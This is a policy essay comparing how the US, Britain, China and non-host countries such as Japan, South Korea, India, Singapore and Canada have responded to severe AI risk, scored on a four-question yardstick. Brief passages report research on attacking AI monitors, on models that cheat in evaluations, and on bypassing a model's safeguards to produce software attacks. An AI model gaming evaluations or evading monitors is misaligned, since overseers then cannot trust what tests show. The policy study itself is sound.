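Researchers' choice of topics is another sign of concern, and it doesn't depend on survey wording. The best measure is the share of a country's AI papers that are about safety, because the raw number mostly reflects the size of its AI field. A country with 200 safety papers among 10,000 AI papers has a share of 2%, while one with only 30 among 1,000 has a share of 3%. If researchers nearer the labs are more concerned, the share should be higher in host countries.

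The idea that researchers nearer the labs are more concerned seems to fit China poorly. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory found in 2024 that Chinese organisations were less prominent in AI safety than in other areas of AI research, while American ones led in safety. The data mostly predate DeepSeek's success, and Chinese interest in safety has grown since, so a newer count might show a smaller gap. Here too, it would be better to compare China with Japan than with the United States.

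A count of safety papers by country would depend on how safety is defined. A broad definition includes work on making image classifiers reliable or reducing bias, which researchers can do without fearing catastrophe. If the count is limited to topics such as loss of control, smaller countries have so few papers that one active laboratory could change a country's rank. Migration also complicates the comparison, since a Korean scientist who moves to California to study alignment adds to the American total.

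Publication counts may also miss much of the labs' own work. O'Donovan and colleagues expect research to become more secretive as companies take over more of it, which would make host countries' safety research look smaller than it is.

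## What the American, British and Chinese governments have done

The United States, Britain and China have all acted on severe AI risks since 2023, but in different ways, and American policy has gone through sharp reversals. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to force two frontier models off the market, six months after President Trump ordered a legal campaign against the states' AI laws. Britain has the longest record of testing models for dangerous capabilities but little power to stop one. China has published detailed guidance on loss of control, while its binding rules are mostly about political content. The leading American and British labs did not move during this period, so hosting alone can't explain why official concern changed.

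### A yardstick for official concern

Four questions can measure official concern in any country, with or without a frontier lab:

- Does a law or national strategy name catastrophic risk, or a specific form of it such as loss of control?
- Does a public body test frontier models for it?
- How much money and how many staff does the government give to this work, relative to the size of its AI programme?
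- Can the government delay or stop a model because of it?

Host countries have more power over the labs, so the question about stopping a model favours them. A comparison with countries that have no frontier lab should therefore use mainly the other three questions.

A government may acquire the power to block a model in order to censor it or to keep it from a rival. Such a power is evidence of concern about catastrophe only if officials use it to prevent one.

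Public statements are weak evidence of how worried a government is, because they are easy to make. At Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". All three host countries signed, but Japan, South Korea, India and Singapore did too, so the declaration can't show which governments were more worried.

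Official vocabulary also changes for reasons unrelated to risk. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" in official use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the new term is "super intelligence" and that Trump's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition. In safety research, superintelligence means AI far more capable than people, so a count of such words in American documents would now show a large rise in apparent concern, mostly because of the renaming.

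Official statements can also understate what governments are doing about AI safety. Kraus (2025) points out in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that the word "safety" doesn't appear in the 2025 statement on AI by the G7, a group of rich democracies. Yet Britain and the United States, both members, kept testing models for dangerous capabilities that year.

### The United States

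President Biden's executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, issued on 30 October 2023, required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. The government could demand information from a lab but had no clear power to stop a model. The US AI Safety Institute followed in November, and Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024. That was less than a tenth of the £100 million Britain had announced for its own taskforce, although the British sum was start-up money, not a yearly budget.

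Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. A few weeks later Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety" at the Paris summit. The administration then renamed the institute CAISI and gave it the extra job of protecting American companies from burdensome foreign regulation. In December Trump signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which called for "minimally burdensome" national rules and set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

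Part of this shift had little to do with catastrophic risk. Kraus describes a belief among some Republicans that "AI safety" is often a euphemism for left-wing social policy, and the administration wanted to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guidance on AI risk. CAISI still tested models, but the administration had dropped the reporting requirement and was attacking the states' rules without passing federal ones. The decline in official concern therefore went beyond a change in vocabulary.

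The US government's concern rose again in 2026, under the same president. In April Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company kept it private. On 21 May Trump refused to sign a draft order on testing such models. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", according to Fortune (2026). He signed a version of the order on 2 June.

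That order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed the National Security Agency (NSA) to use a classified process to measure how well models can carry out cyberattacks. A model above a set threshold becomes a "covered frontier model" and falls under the voluntary 30-day access scheme. One clause rules out using the order to create a mandatory licence. The order is good evidence of worry about cyberattacks, but only indirect evidence of worry about catastrophe, because it never mentions biological weapons or loss of control.

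Ten days later the government acted without a licensing law. The Commerce Department told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence before any foreign person, including the company's own foreign staff in the United States, could use its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it shut the models off for everyone. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), press reports traced the letter to another American company, which had told senior officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and get working attacks on software.

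On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos restrictions, and four days later it withdrew the controls altogether. DW reported that the department also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first.

The controls had a weak legal basis. For years the department had told companies that remote access to cloud software was not an export, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for a licence requirement covering all foreigners worldwide. One Anthropic customer sued. A senior official later told Congress that the department had imposed the controls without consulting other agencies, according to S&P Global (2026).

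Export controls also work better against some dangers than others. They can keep a hacking tool from foreign spies, but a model that escaped its developers' control during training could do damage before anyone exported it.

The American government reportedly completed its voluntary testing scheme in August but kept the text secret. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the scheme "voluntary" in name only. Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) explains that the campaign group Protect Democracy is suing for information about it. The scheme leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). That is a large gap if the aim is to prevent catastrophe, because nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

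After lab staff's warnings in September, the administration began to address risks other than cyberattacks. Six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In October a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told labs to report rogue behaviour by their models, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

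By December, each company in the accord had agreed to hire an outside auditor and form a team to monitor model safety by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards for technical controls by 31 January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company could therefore meet the deadline for hiring an auditor just by signing a contract.

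Three states, California, New York and Illinois, have passed binding laws on frontier models that cover transparency, safety plans and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law requires developers to report loss-of-control events, as GCSP notes, so state law addresses catastrophic risk more clearly than any of Trump's federal orders.

Congress may change that. In July, members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set national standards for assessing catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A revised version and two newer proposals, the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act, would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest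 AI bills yet* (2026).

Of the three proposals, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing the fear of losing control of AI. It would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of their development, which would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, and most other measures after 18 months. The draft has one Republican supporter. None of the three is law, so they are evidence of concern in Congress but currently give the government no new powers.

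### Britain

Britain announced £100 million for its Foundation Model Taskforce in early 2023, months before the Bletchley summit and before most governments had a policy on AI risk. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. Many of the institute's staff came from OpenAI and Google, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). This supports the information and community mechanisms, because a country with frontier labs has more such people to hire. But several came from American companies, and another government could recruit them with good enough jobs.

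In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Britain also joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris AI summit's statement. Dropping work on bias left the institute more focused on dangers that could kill many people, even though these choices looked like a retreat from safety.

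In May 2026 reporters watched four experts from the UK's AI Security Institute try to trick a chatbot into giving instructions for making anthrax. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes a public assessment based on two years of tests in cyber, chemistry and biology.

The AI Security Institute also studies loss of control. In July 2026 it published early lessons from attacking the monitors that frontier companies use to watch their own AI systems, along with research on models that cheat in evaluations. If a model can cheat in a test, the test may not show how it would behave after release. A government that only wanted to look concerned would have little reason to fund such technical work.

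Britain's power to stop a model is weaker. In August 2025 Kraus found that ministers were still delaying a law on AI, although they had already published a plan for AI's economic opportunities. The AI Security Institute has depended on companies agreeing to share their models, and most of those companies are American.

Britain still has that dependence even though it hosts DeepMind's researchers. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks whether the secret American scheme prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the British institute could lose early access to many of the models it was set up to test. Britain would then be in much the same position as a country without a frontier lab, which would suggest that who owns the labs matters more than where their researchers work.

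### China

China's fullest official account of catastrophic risk is the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the country's most influential AI standards body, published the first version in September 2024. It published the second a year later with the national computer emergency centre. Both bodies report to the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet. Alibaba, Huawei and leading universities helped draft the framework.

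The second version of the framework goes further on catastrophic risk. It warns that terrorists could use AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and advises developers to remove sensitive material on these subjects from training data. To address loss of control, it proposes "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) quotes the legal scholar Hong Yanqing, who considers the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important updates. A researcher at the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote on the regulator's website that the framework aims to protect humanity's long-term survival, according to China Daily (2025).

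Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework's main audience is domestic, although it has an official English translation and China uses AI safety in its diplomacy. TC260 released the second version at a Chinese cybersecurity event, a week before the UN General Assembly, where it would have had a foreign audience. The framework is not binding, so it might be mainly for show, but the first version led to a plan for technical standards within four months. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, had taken effect by October 2025.

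Those labelling standards, like most of China's binding AI rules, deal with information. Since 2023, developers have had to pass a security assessment before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. The government can therefore keep a model off the Chinese market, a power the American government had to improvise. But China has made its binding rules mainly to control politically sensitive content. As of October 2025, no comparable rule required developers to show that a model couldn't help make a weapon or escape control.

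Testing is less developed in China than in Britain or the United States. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia, an AI safety organisation, have written a framework that requires tests for extreme risks before release, according to GCSP. The framework is an important model for other developers, but it is the laboratory's own policy and doesn't bind DeepSeek or Moonshot AI. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the founders of China's counterpart to the safety institutes wanted a body that could take part in international discussions of frontier risk. Sheehan and Singer judged that China's system for evaluating frontier risks lagged behind the American one and that Beijing still gave more weight to development than to risk.

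### How the three compare

| Question | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk in law or strategy | In state laws and federal bills; the June 2026 order covers cyber risks | In the 2023 summit declaration | In non-binding guidance, in more detail since 2025 |
| Public testing | CAISI, and the NSA for cyber | AI Security Institute | Less developed as of October 2025 |
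| Known money | Up to $10 million for the institute in 2024 | £100 million announced in 2023 | No comparable figure |
| Power to stop a model | Export controls, used in June 2026 on uncertain legal grounds | No AI law as of August 2025 | Assessment before launch, mainly for content |

Britain is strongest on testing, the United States is strongest on intervention, and China has the most explicit guidance on loss of control, so the three governments don't share a single pattern that hosting frontier labs could explain. Each has done something substantial about severe AI risks, as the proximity hypothesis predicts, but that supports the hypothesis only if similar governments without frontier labs have done less.

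### Changes in concern while the labs stayed put

The United States hosted the leading labs in 2023, 2025 and 2026. Over those years its government built a safety institute, turned against safety rules, and then forced a company to withdraw two models. Hosting the labs could still raise the average level of American concern, but it can't explain why that level changed so much, because the country hosted them throughout.

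The change of president explains much of the fall in 2025. Kraus also cites competition with China, lobbying, and growing evidence that AI was profitable. He points out that France had turned against strict rules in late 2023, so Trump can't fully explain the wider retreat. Trump was also still president when American policy changed direction in 2026.

The United States and China moved in opposite directions in 2025. In July the White House published a plan that described AI as too important to "smother in bureaucracy", and in September China's TC260 expanded its framework's guidance on loss of control. The first version of the framework and the Communist Party's 2024 call for safety oversight both came before DeepSeek's success in January 2025, which brought China close to the frontier. That success could help explain the expansion, as the hypothesis would predict, but not the earlier steps.

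The best reply is that being close to a lab came to matter more as models grew more capable. A government has little to fear from a lab that builds a mediocre chatbot. If the same lab builds a model that can break into banks, nearby officials may hear about it first and have the power to respond. Concern in host countries would then rise sharply once models became dangerous enough, even though the labs were in the same places as before.

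The timing in 2026 fits this reply. The law firm Lewis Brisbois says the arrival of new frontier models prompted the June order, and CIO Dive links the reviews to concerns raised by Mythos, which was still private at the time. The complaint that led to the export controls also came from an American company with access to senior officials. The hypothesis relies on private information and contact of this kind.

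But capability also grew throughout 2025, while official concern in Washington fell. So the reply needs a capability threshold, such as the ability to find serious software flaws without expert help. Its supporters should name that threshold before they look at the policies, because otherwise they could choose one to fit any rise or fall in concern.

Another, simpler explanation for the later American measures is that politicians may have been responding to voters. The accord and the task force came soon after lab staff had alarmed the public, and just before midterm elections in which AI was an issue. If the same news alarmed voters abroad equally, hosting the labs would have had little extra effect.

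The most useful evidence would compare how much host and non-host governments changed after Mythos. Researchers could give each government one point for each of the four questions it satisfied, before Mythos and again a year afterwards. If the American score rose from one to three and the Japanese score from one to two, only the extra American point could count as a possible effect of hosting. Equal rises would suggest that governments were reacting to the technology itself, wherever its developers worked. Because host countries have an advantage on the question about the power to stop a model, the researchers should also repeat the calculation without it.

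Official records could show whether access caused the concern. If it did, American officials should have received private briefings or test results before they changed their minds, and the agencies that received them, such as the NSA, should have worried earlier than the rest of the government. Evidence that American officials mostly learned about Mythos from the news would weaken that explanation, because officials in Tokyo could read the same reports.

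China offers a test, independent of American politics, of whether capability and proximity together raise concern. Its best models trailed the frontier by about four to nine months in 2026, so one might match the April version of Mythos between August 2026 and January 2027. If the idea is right, the Chinese government should begin to restrict its own labs' most dangerous models at about the time they reach that level. If it tightened its rules soon after Mythos appeared, the cause would more likely be fear of an American model. If a Chinese model reached that level and the government still regulated little except content, the idea would have failed in the second-largest host country.

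## What capable governments without frontier labs have done

Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada have all taken steps against severe AI risks, while India has done much less. Host governments score higher on the four-question yardstick, but much of their lead comes from the power to stop a model. Japan has no frontier lab, yet its government has become noticeably more concerned since Anthropic revealed Mythos in April 2026.

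### Japan

Japan's AI Promotion Act of May 2025 gives companies no duties backed by penalties. Article 16 lets officials study AI trends and incidents, then offer guidance and advice. The first strategy under the Act, the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), lists "misjudgments, hallucinations, and inappropriate outputs" as technical risks and adds social risks such as bias, crime and disinformation. Its only example of a national security risk is cyberattacks, and it doesn't mention catastrophe.

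Japan's cabinet planned to revise its AI strategy about once a year but did so after seven months. Adnkronos' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026) reports that officials had models such as Mythos in mind. The new version, *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), tells the police and other agencies to prepare for AI-assisted "CBRNE terrorism" (attacks with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons). It also assigns Japan's AI safety institute to evaluate "highly capable frontier AI" for threats to national security. The plan does not list loss of control as a risk, and it mentions "AI creating AI" as a sign of progress.

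Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi went further on 9 November, when she spoke online to a meeting hosted by France. She called loss of control a new security challenge, according to Jiji Press' *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026). But she didn't sign the meeting's final document, as Ziegler (2026) notes in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*.

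Nine days later a Cabinet Office working group proposed binding rules that would require providers of highly capable AI to take safety measures and report serious harm, and would let the government issue orders to them. The rules would cover cyberattacks, CBRNE terrorism and AI that behaves unexpectedly and seriously disrupts society. The last is the closest Japanese policy has come to a rule on loss of control. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026), a Japanese news report, reports that companies would be penalized only for ignoring a request or an order, not for the unsafe conduct itself. The draft does not specify the capability threshold, the size of the penalties or the date of any bill, and it calls regulating AI development itself inappropriate.

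The working group wanted stronger powers because some AI companies had refused to cooperate when officials investigated them under Article 16. The proposed rules would therefore also apply to foreign services with a certain level of use in Japan. The draft cites Californian and European law as precedents, so Japan is partly following other governments.

Anthropic's Japanese subsidiary told the group that voluntary efforts were insufficient and supported binding duties for frontier developers, including a risk report every six months. Google asked the government not to impose duties before release. American labs can evidently inform and lobby officials in Tokyo without doing their main research there, which weakens the case that a lab's location matters.

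The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) opened in February 2024. It defines AI safety broadly, in terms of fairness, privacy, security and transparency. It writes guides for companies, takes part in international tests and offers a free evaluation tool, according to J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). It signed a cooperation agreement with Anthropic in October 2025.

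It is less clear whether J-AISI tests frontier models itself. Haggard and McKinney (2026) write in *For the Future of AI Governance, Look to Asia* that it "now conducts frontier model evaluations". But in March the institute was still planning to start building facilities for independent evaluation, and then to test frontier models for misuse. The July plan also describes frontier evaluation as work to strengthen. The institute may have begun such tests since, but there is little sign yet of a regular programme like Britain's.

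Staffing is the main obstacle. In March J-AISI had about 30 people, including part-timers, while CAISI had about 60 and the British institute about 200. The December plan had ordered J-AISI to double its staff immediately, with Britain as the benchmark. J-AISI blames a shortage of AI specialists and limits on civil-service pay. Money should be less of a problem, because the British institute's initial budget was equivalent to about 20 billion yen, roughly a twentieth of the aid Japan's industry ministry announced for a single model project. By July J-AISI had reorganised its six teams into three, one of which handles evaluation and research (J-AISI, 2026).

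### South Korea

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union signed a statement of intent to link their safety institutes in a network, according to *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024). Ministers issued a separate statement on severe risks, including AI that helps to make chemical or biological weapons or that evades human oversight. India joined that statement too, so it is no better than the Bletchley declaration for telling which governments worry more about these risks.

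South Korea's domestic law is more informative. Parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Officials presented it as the first national law with safety duties for frontier models (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). The claim holds only for countries, because the European Union and California already had such rules.

The Act's main safety-related rules apply to "high-impact" systems, which people use in sensitive areas such as medicine or hiring, and "high-performance" systems, which took a very large amount of computation to train. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out that a single system can be both. Only the high-performance category specifically addresses frontier models.

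Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) gives the threshold as 10²⁶ operations of training compute. Developers of models above it may have to adopt a "risk management plan", protect users throughout the system's life and report to the government. None of these duties is specifically about catastrophe, but a rule based on training compute rather than use makes most sense if legislators fear abilities that nobody planned.

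The Korean threshold may miss many important models. By Epoch AI's speculative estimates, training Grok 4 took about five times the threshold, while training GPT-5 took only about 60% of it. The European Union's threshold for presuming systemic risk, 10²⁵ operations, would cover both. The Korean threshold follows the American one, so the Korean government seems to have chosen consistency with the main host country over wider coverage. Korea's own models are probably well below the threshold, so the rule places little burden on domestic companies for now.

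South Korea's enforcement is gentle. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reports that in December 2025 the science ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties but promised to suspend fines temporarily. According to AlgeriaTech's *What the Law Actually Says*, the suspension lasts until January 2027 and the highest fine is 30 million won (about $22,000), which is trivial for a frontier lab. More importantly, the same article reports that the ministry can already order companies to suspend services it considers a safety threat. If so, South Korea has a clearer legal power to stop a model than Britain does.

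Accounts of the final decree conflict, however. Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* says that the decree omits the safety provisions in the earlier drafts. Haggard and McKinney write that the decree fixed the law's main parameters, and the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* says that the Act and decree together create basic safety obligations. The second reading is more likely, since several accounts support it. If Digital Policy Alert is right, the duties exist in the Act, but companies may lack a legal threshold for deciding whether they apply.

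South Korea's AI safety institute opened in November 2024. In October 2026, its staff presented their policy research, model evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) at a two-day workshop with their Japanese counterpart, J-AISI. About 30 people attended the workshop, which was the two institutes' first joint technical meeting (春夏冬, 2026, *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介*). Although the South Korean institute does this technical work, Haggard and McKinney consider its operational mandate unsettled.

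### India

India's government published AI governance guidelines in November 2025 that include the principle "Innovation over Restraint". They list loss of control among AI's risks, but mainly as a possible threat to public order and safety. The guidelines are voluntary, and the government saw no immediate need for a separate AI law.

India's government announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025. The institute works through universities and other partners, and its early projects covered topics such as bias, deepfakes, privacy and making models forget data. This research can reduce harm, but little of it addresses weapons or loss of control, and the institute has no known programme for testing frontier models.

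The budget suggests similar priorities. The IndiaAI Mission of 2024 set aside about 20 crore rupees (200 million) for safe and trusted AI, or 0.2% of a total of about 10,372 crore. It set aside more than 40% for computing power.

Some Indian supporters of an institute also saw it as a way to avoid regulation. Mohanty and Bharadwaj argued in 2024 that the private sector would probably support one, because national testing capacity could "counteract burdensome regulation". A government could accept that argument without fearing catastrophe.

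In March 2024, India's technology ministry told platforms to get permission before offering under-tested AI models to the public. It was mainly worried about biased answers and elections. The ministry dropped the requirement about two weeks later, after companies objected. The episode shows that a government without a frontier lab can threaten to keep models off its market, but may quickly back down.

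The AI Impact Summit of February 2026 focused on development, but safety specialists also made use of it. The international network of institutes met alongside the summit, although India isn't a member of the network. At a side event, Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic, called for a slowdown in the race to superintelligence, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). A safety group that holds similar events at every summit helped organise the session, so it is poor evidence of the Indian government's views.

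### Singapore

Singapore has no general AI law and has concentrated on testing and research. In 2024 the government made an existing centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety institute. The institute has helped lead the international network's joint tests, in which several countries run the same evaluations and compare methods. The second round, in 2025, tested how safely models behave in different languages, and the third tested AI agents.

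These tests are useful because most evaluations are in English, and a model may refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in another language. But they are only indirect evidence of concern about catastrophe, because they mostly cover ordinary harms such as fraud and leaked data. Singapore also runs an international red-teaming challenge, to which J-AISI brought Japanese security companies in January 2026.

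Singapore addresses catastrophic AI risk more directly through research. In April 2025 it brought together scientists from Chinese and American institutions, including several frontier labs, to agree on research priorities. The resulting Singapore Consensus covers dangerous capabilities and ways to keep control of advanced systems. But scientists wrote it, and it doesn't commit the government to anything.

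Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, explained the strategy at the New Delhi session. According to Digital Watch, she said that small states can't set the rules for systems that come from elsewhere, but can turn science into policy and help write common standards. She compared the task to aviation, where regulators set the distance between aircraft on a runway only after research, tests and simulations. Her priorities for the following year were a second edition of the consensus and better testing tools.

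### Canada

Canada created its AI safety institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. That was about 2% of a C$2.4 billion AI package, roughly ten times the Indian share. The institute funds research and takes part in the network's joint tests. Vancouver hosted the network's third meeting in July 2025.

Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have let a minister order a company to stop using a high-impact system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. The bill died in January 2025 when the prime minister suspended Parliament. The country's first minister for AI, Evan Solomon, took office that May and soon said that Canada had put too much emphasis on warnings and regulation.

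In November 2026 Canada joined the French-led call that Takaichi didn't sign (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026). The text calls the opportunities and risks of frontier models "inherently global", which could include catastrophe but doesn't name it (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral also signed and promised shutdown mechanisms. The French group CeSIA objected that the call lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026).

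Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton have made catastrophic risk unusually visible in Canada. Bengio has advised the government on AI and founded LawZero, a safety research organisation in Montreal. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Their warnings probably made it easier for politicians to fund an institute, but they didn't lead to a binding law, and Solomon's change of emphasis came when both men were most famous.

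Bengio's largest official role came from Britain, which asked him to chair the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review it commissioned after the Bletchley summit. A leading scientist can evidently influence foreign governments as well as his own, so having such a scientist in the country may matter less than the community mechanism suggests.

### What the more concerned governments share

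Hosting a summit in the series that began at Bletchley is a poor sign of how worried a government is about catastrophic AI risk. South Korea and India have both hosted one, but they differ greatly in what they have done at home. Singapore and Canada have hosted none. This pattern fits the diplomatic explanation.

The desire for diplomatic influence explains Japan's actions less well. Its second plan and draft rules came after the summits had turned towards investment, when safety work brought less prestige. The workshop with South Korea was small and attracted little attention. Takaichi also didn't sign the Paris document, which would have been an easy way to look concerned. But her government wants to host an AI summit soon, so influence may be part of the motive.

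Famous scientists help to explain Canada's actions, which is consistent with the community mechanism, but not those of the other countries in the group. No Japanese or South Korean scientist has warned of extinction nearly as prominently as Bengio or Hinton, yet South Korea has gone further than Canada in law, and Japan may soon do so.

A country that sells chips or other components for AI profits when labs build more, which gives it a reason to play down the danger. But Haggard and McKinney argue that safety rules can make Japanese and Korean AI more trusted abroad, and they advise American researchers to present safety proposals in those terms. A government that wants exports may therefore welcome rules that its own companies can easily meet. Their article is better evidence of how to persuade Japanese and Korean officials than of what those officials fear.

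South Korea also provides a test of the original economic explanation, which is that governments trying to catch up resist limits. Seoul kept the safety duties in its law while spending heavily on national models, but suspended the fines. The catch-up programme therefore seems to have weakened enforcement without removing the law. If the explanation were right, Singapore should have shown more concern than South Korea, but its record is no stronger.

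Singapore's small size explains its choice of work better than it explains its level of concern. A city-state can't put much pressure on OpenAI, but it can offer Chinese and American scientists a place to meet. Canada and Japan have similar records despite their very different populations.

Ties to the United States best fit the pattern across the five countries. Japan, South Korea and Canada are treaty allies, and Singapore is a close security partner. All four belong to the network of institutes, which the United States initiated and Britain now coordinates. India cooperates with the United States but guards its independence, and is outside the network. These ties could influence governments through diplomacy or by giving them earlier information about dangerous models.

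Wealth divides the five countries the same way. Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada are rich enough to staff an institute easily, while India has more urgent uses for public money. Kenya belongs to the network without being rich, but joining costs less than testing frontier models. Language is a weaker explanation than either, since India and Singapore do much official work in English and have no stronger records than Japan and South Korea.

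### Near the frontier without hosting it

The best defence of the proximity hypothesis is that hosting a lab is only the most obvious form of proximity, and that the more concerned countries are close to the frontier in other ways. Their companies supply the labs, their universities trained some of the labs' leading scientists, and their governments get early access through alliances.

The chip supply chain gives this defence some support. Korean companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory that frontier training needs, and Japanese companies dominate the market for silicon wafers, as Haggard and McKinney describe. Either government could in principle slow AI development everywhere by restricting exports, which is the kind of leverage the hypothesis describes. But neither has proposed using it for safety, and a company that sells memory to a lab learns how much the lab is buying but not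 whether its newest model can help to make a weapon.

Contact with frontier labs may explain much of Canada's worry about catastrophic AI risk. Hinton spent a decade at Google, and his former student Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI. But Hinton and Bengio built their reputations at Canadian universities long before those labs existed, so part of the influence ran from Canada to the labs.

Japan's access to Mythos is the strongest example. On 12 May 2026 the US Treasury secretary told Japan's finance minister that Japan would get the model within two weeks, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon* (2026). The government and some banks had it by 5 June, according to Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic's Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026). Two weeks after that, the cabinet published the draft of its tougher plan. The access mechanism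 would produce this order of events, but here it operated in a country without a frontier lab.

Alarm about Mythos may have influenced the draft more than contact with a lab did. Officials had probably begun the draft before they could test the model, but from April they could read about its abilities in the press, as could governments everywhere. J-AISI's agreement with Anthropic also came two months before the first Basic Plan, which still didn't name catastrophe, so contact with a lab was not enough on its own.

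This defence also changes the hypothesis. If suppliers, allies and countries with famous scientists all count as close to the frontier, almost every rich partner of the United States does, and the location of the labs no longer explains much. Supporters would need to choose a measure of contact before looking at policy. They could use the date a government first tested an unreleased frontier model. If governments with early access tightened their policies sooner than similar governments that relied on the news, contact would be a good explanation, and hosting labs would be only one way to gain contact.

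### The eight governments compared

The table gives one point for a clear yes to each question, half a point for a partial one and none for a no. The total is a range where a country has no comparable figure for staff or money. Britain gets full marks for testing because its AI Security Institute has evaluated frontier systems since November 2023, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The half points are judgements, and a stricter reader could reasonably give South Korea no points for naming the risk, since its law singles out large models without specifying what they might do.

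Host governments score between 2 and 3, and the others between ½ and 2½, which gives the hypothesis some support. Without the question about stopping a model, the American lead over Japan shrinks from one and a half points to half a point, and South Korea and Singapore could equal the United States. The leverage mechanism predicts this pattern.

The scores also allow an early comparison of the two countries before and after Mythos. The United States rises from 2 to 3, entirely because of the June export controls. Japan rises from 1 to 1½ because its second plan names CBRNE terrorism. Of the two, only Japan gained on the three questions that don't concern export controls. The scale is too coarse for that difference to mean much, since CAISI had already earned the United States the full point for testing and the NSA's new work couldn't add to it. If Japan's draft rules become law, Japan could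 gain another point and match Britain's score.

| Government | Names the risk | Tests frontier models | Staff and money | Can stop a model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | ½: state laws do, federal law doesn't | 1: CAISI and the NSA | ½: about 60 staff at CAISI, few for the largest AI industry | 1: forced two models off the market in June 2026 | 3 |
| Britain | ½: in its institute's work, not in law | 1: since November 2023 | 1: about 200 staff | 0: no AI law as of August 2025 | 2½ |
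| China | 1: official guidance covers weapons and loss of control | ½: less developed as of October 2025 | No comparable figure | ½: can block a launch, mainly over content | 2 to 3 |
| South Korea | ½: law covers the largest models without naming catastrophe | ½: evaluates models, but its mandate is unsettled | No comparable figure | ½: reported power to suspend unsafe services | 1½ to 2½ |
| Japan | ½: CBRNE terrorism in the 2026 plan | ½: joint tests, with its own frontier testing at an early stage | ½: about 30 staff in March 2026, with orders to expand | 0: draft rules only | 1½ |
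| Canada | ½: joined the Paris Call on frontier AI risks | ½: joint tests | ½: about 2% of the 2024 AI package | 0: the bill with this power died in 2025 | 1½ |
| Singapore | ½: in research priorities it sponsored | ½: helps to lead joint tests, largely on ordinary harms | No comparable figure | 0: no general AI law | 1 to 2 |
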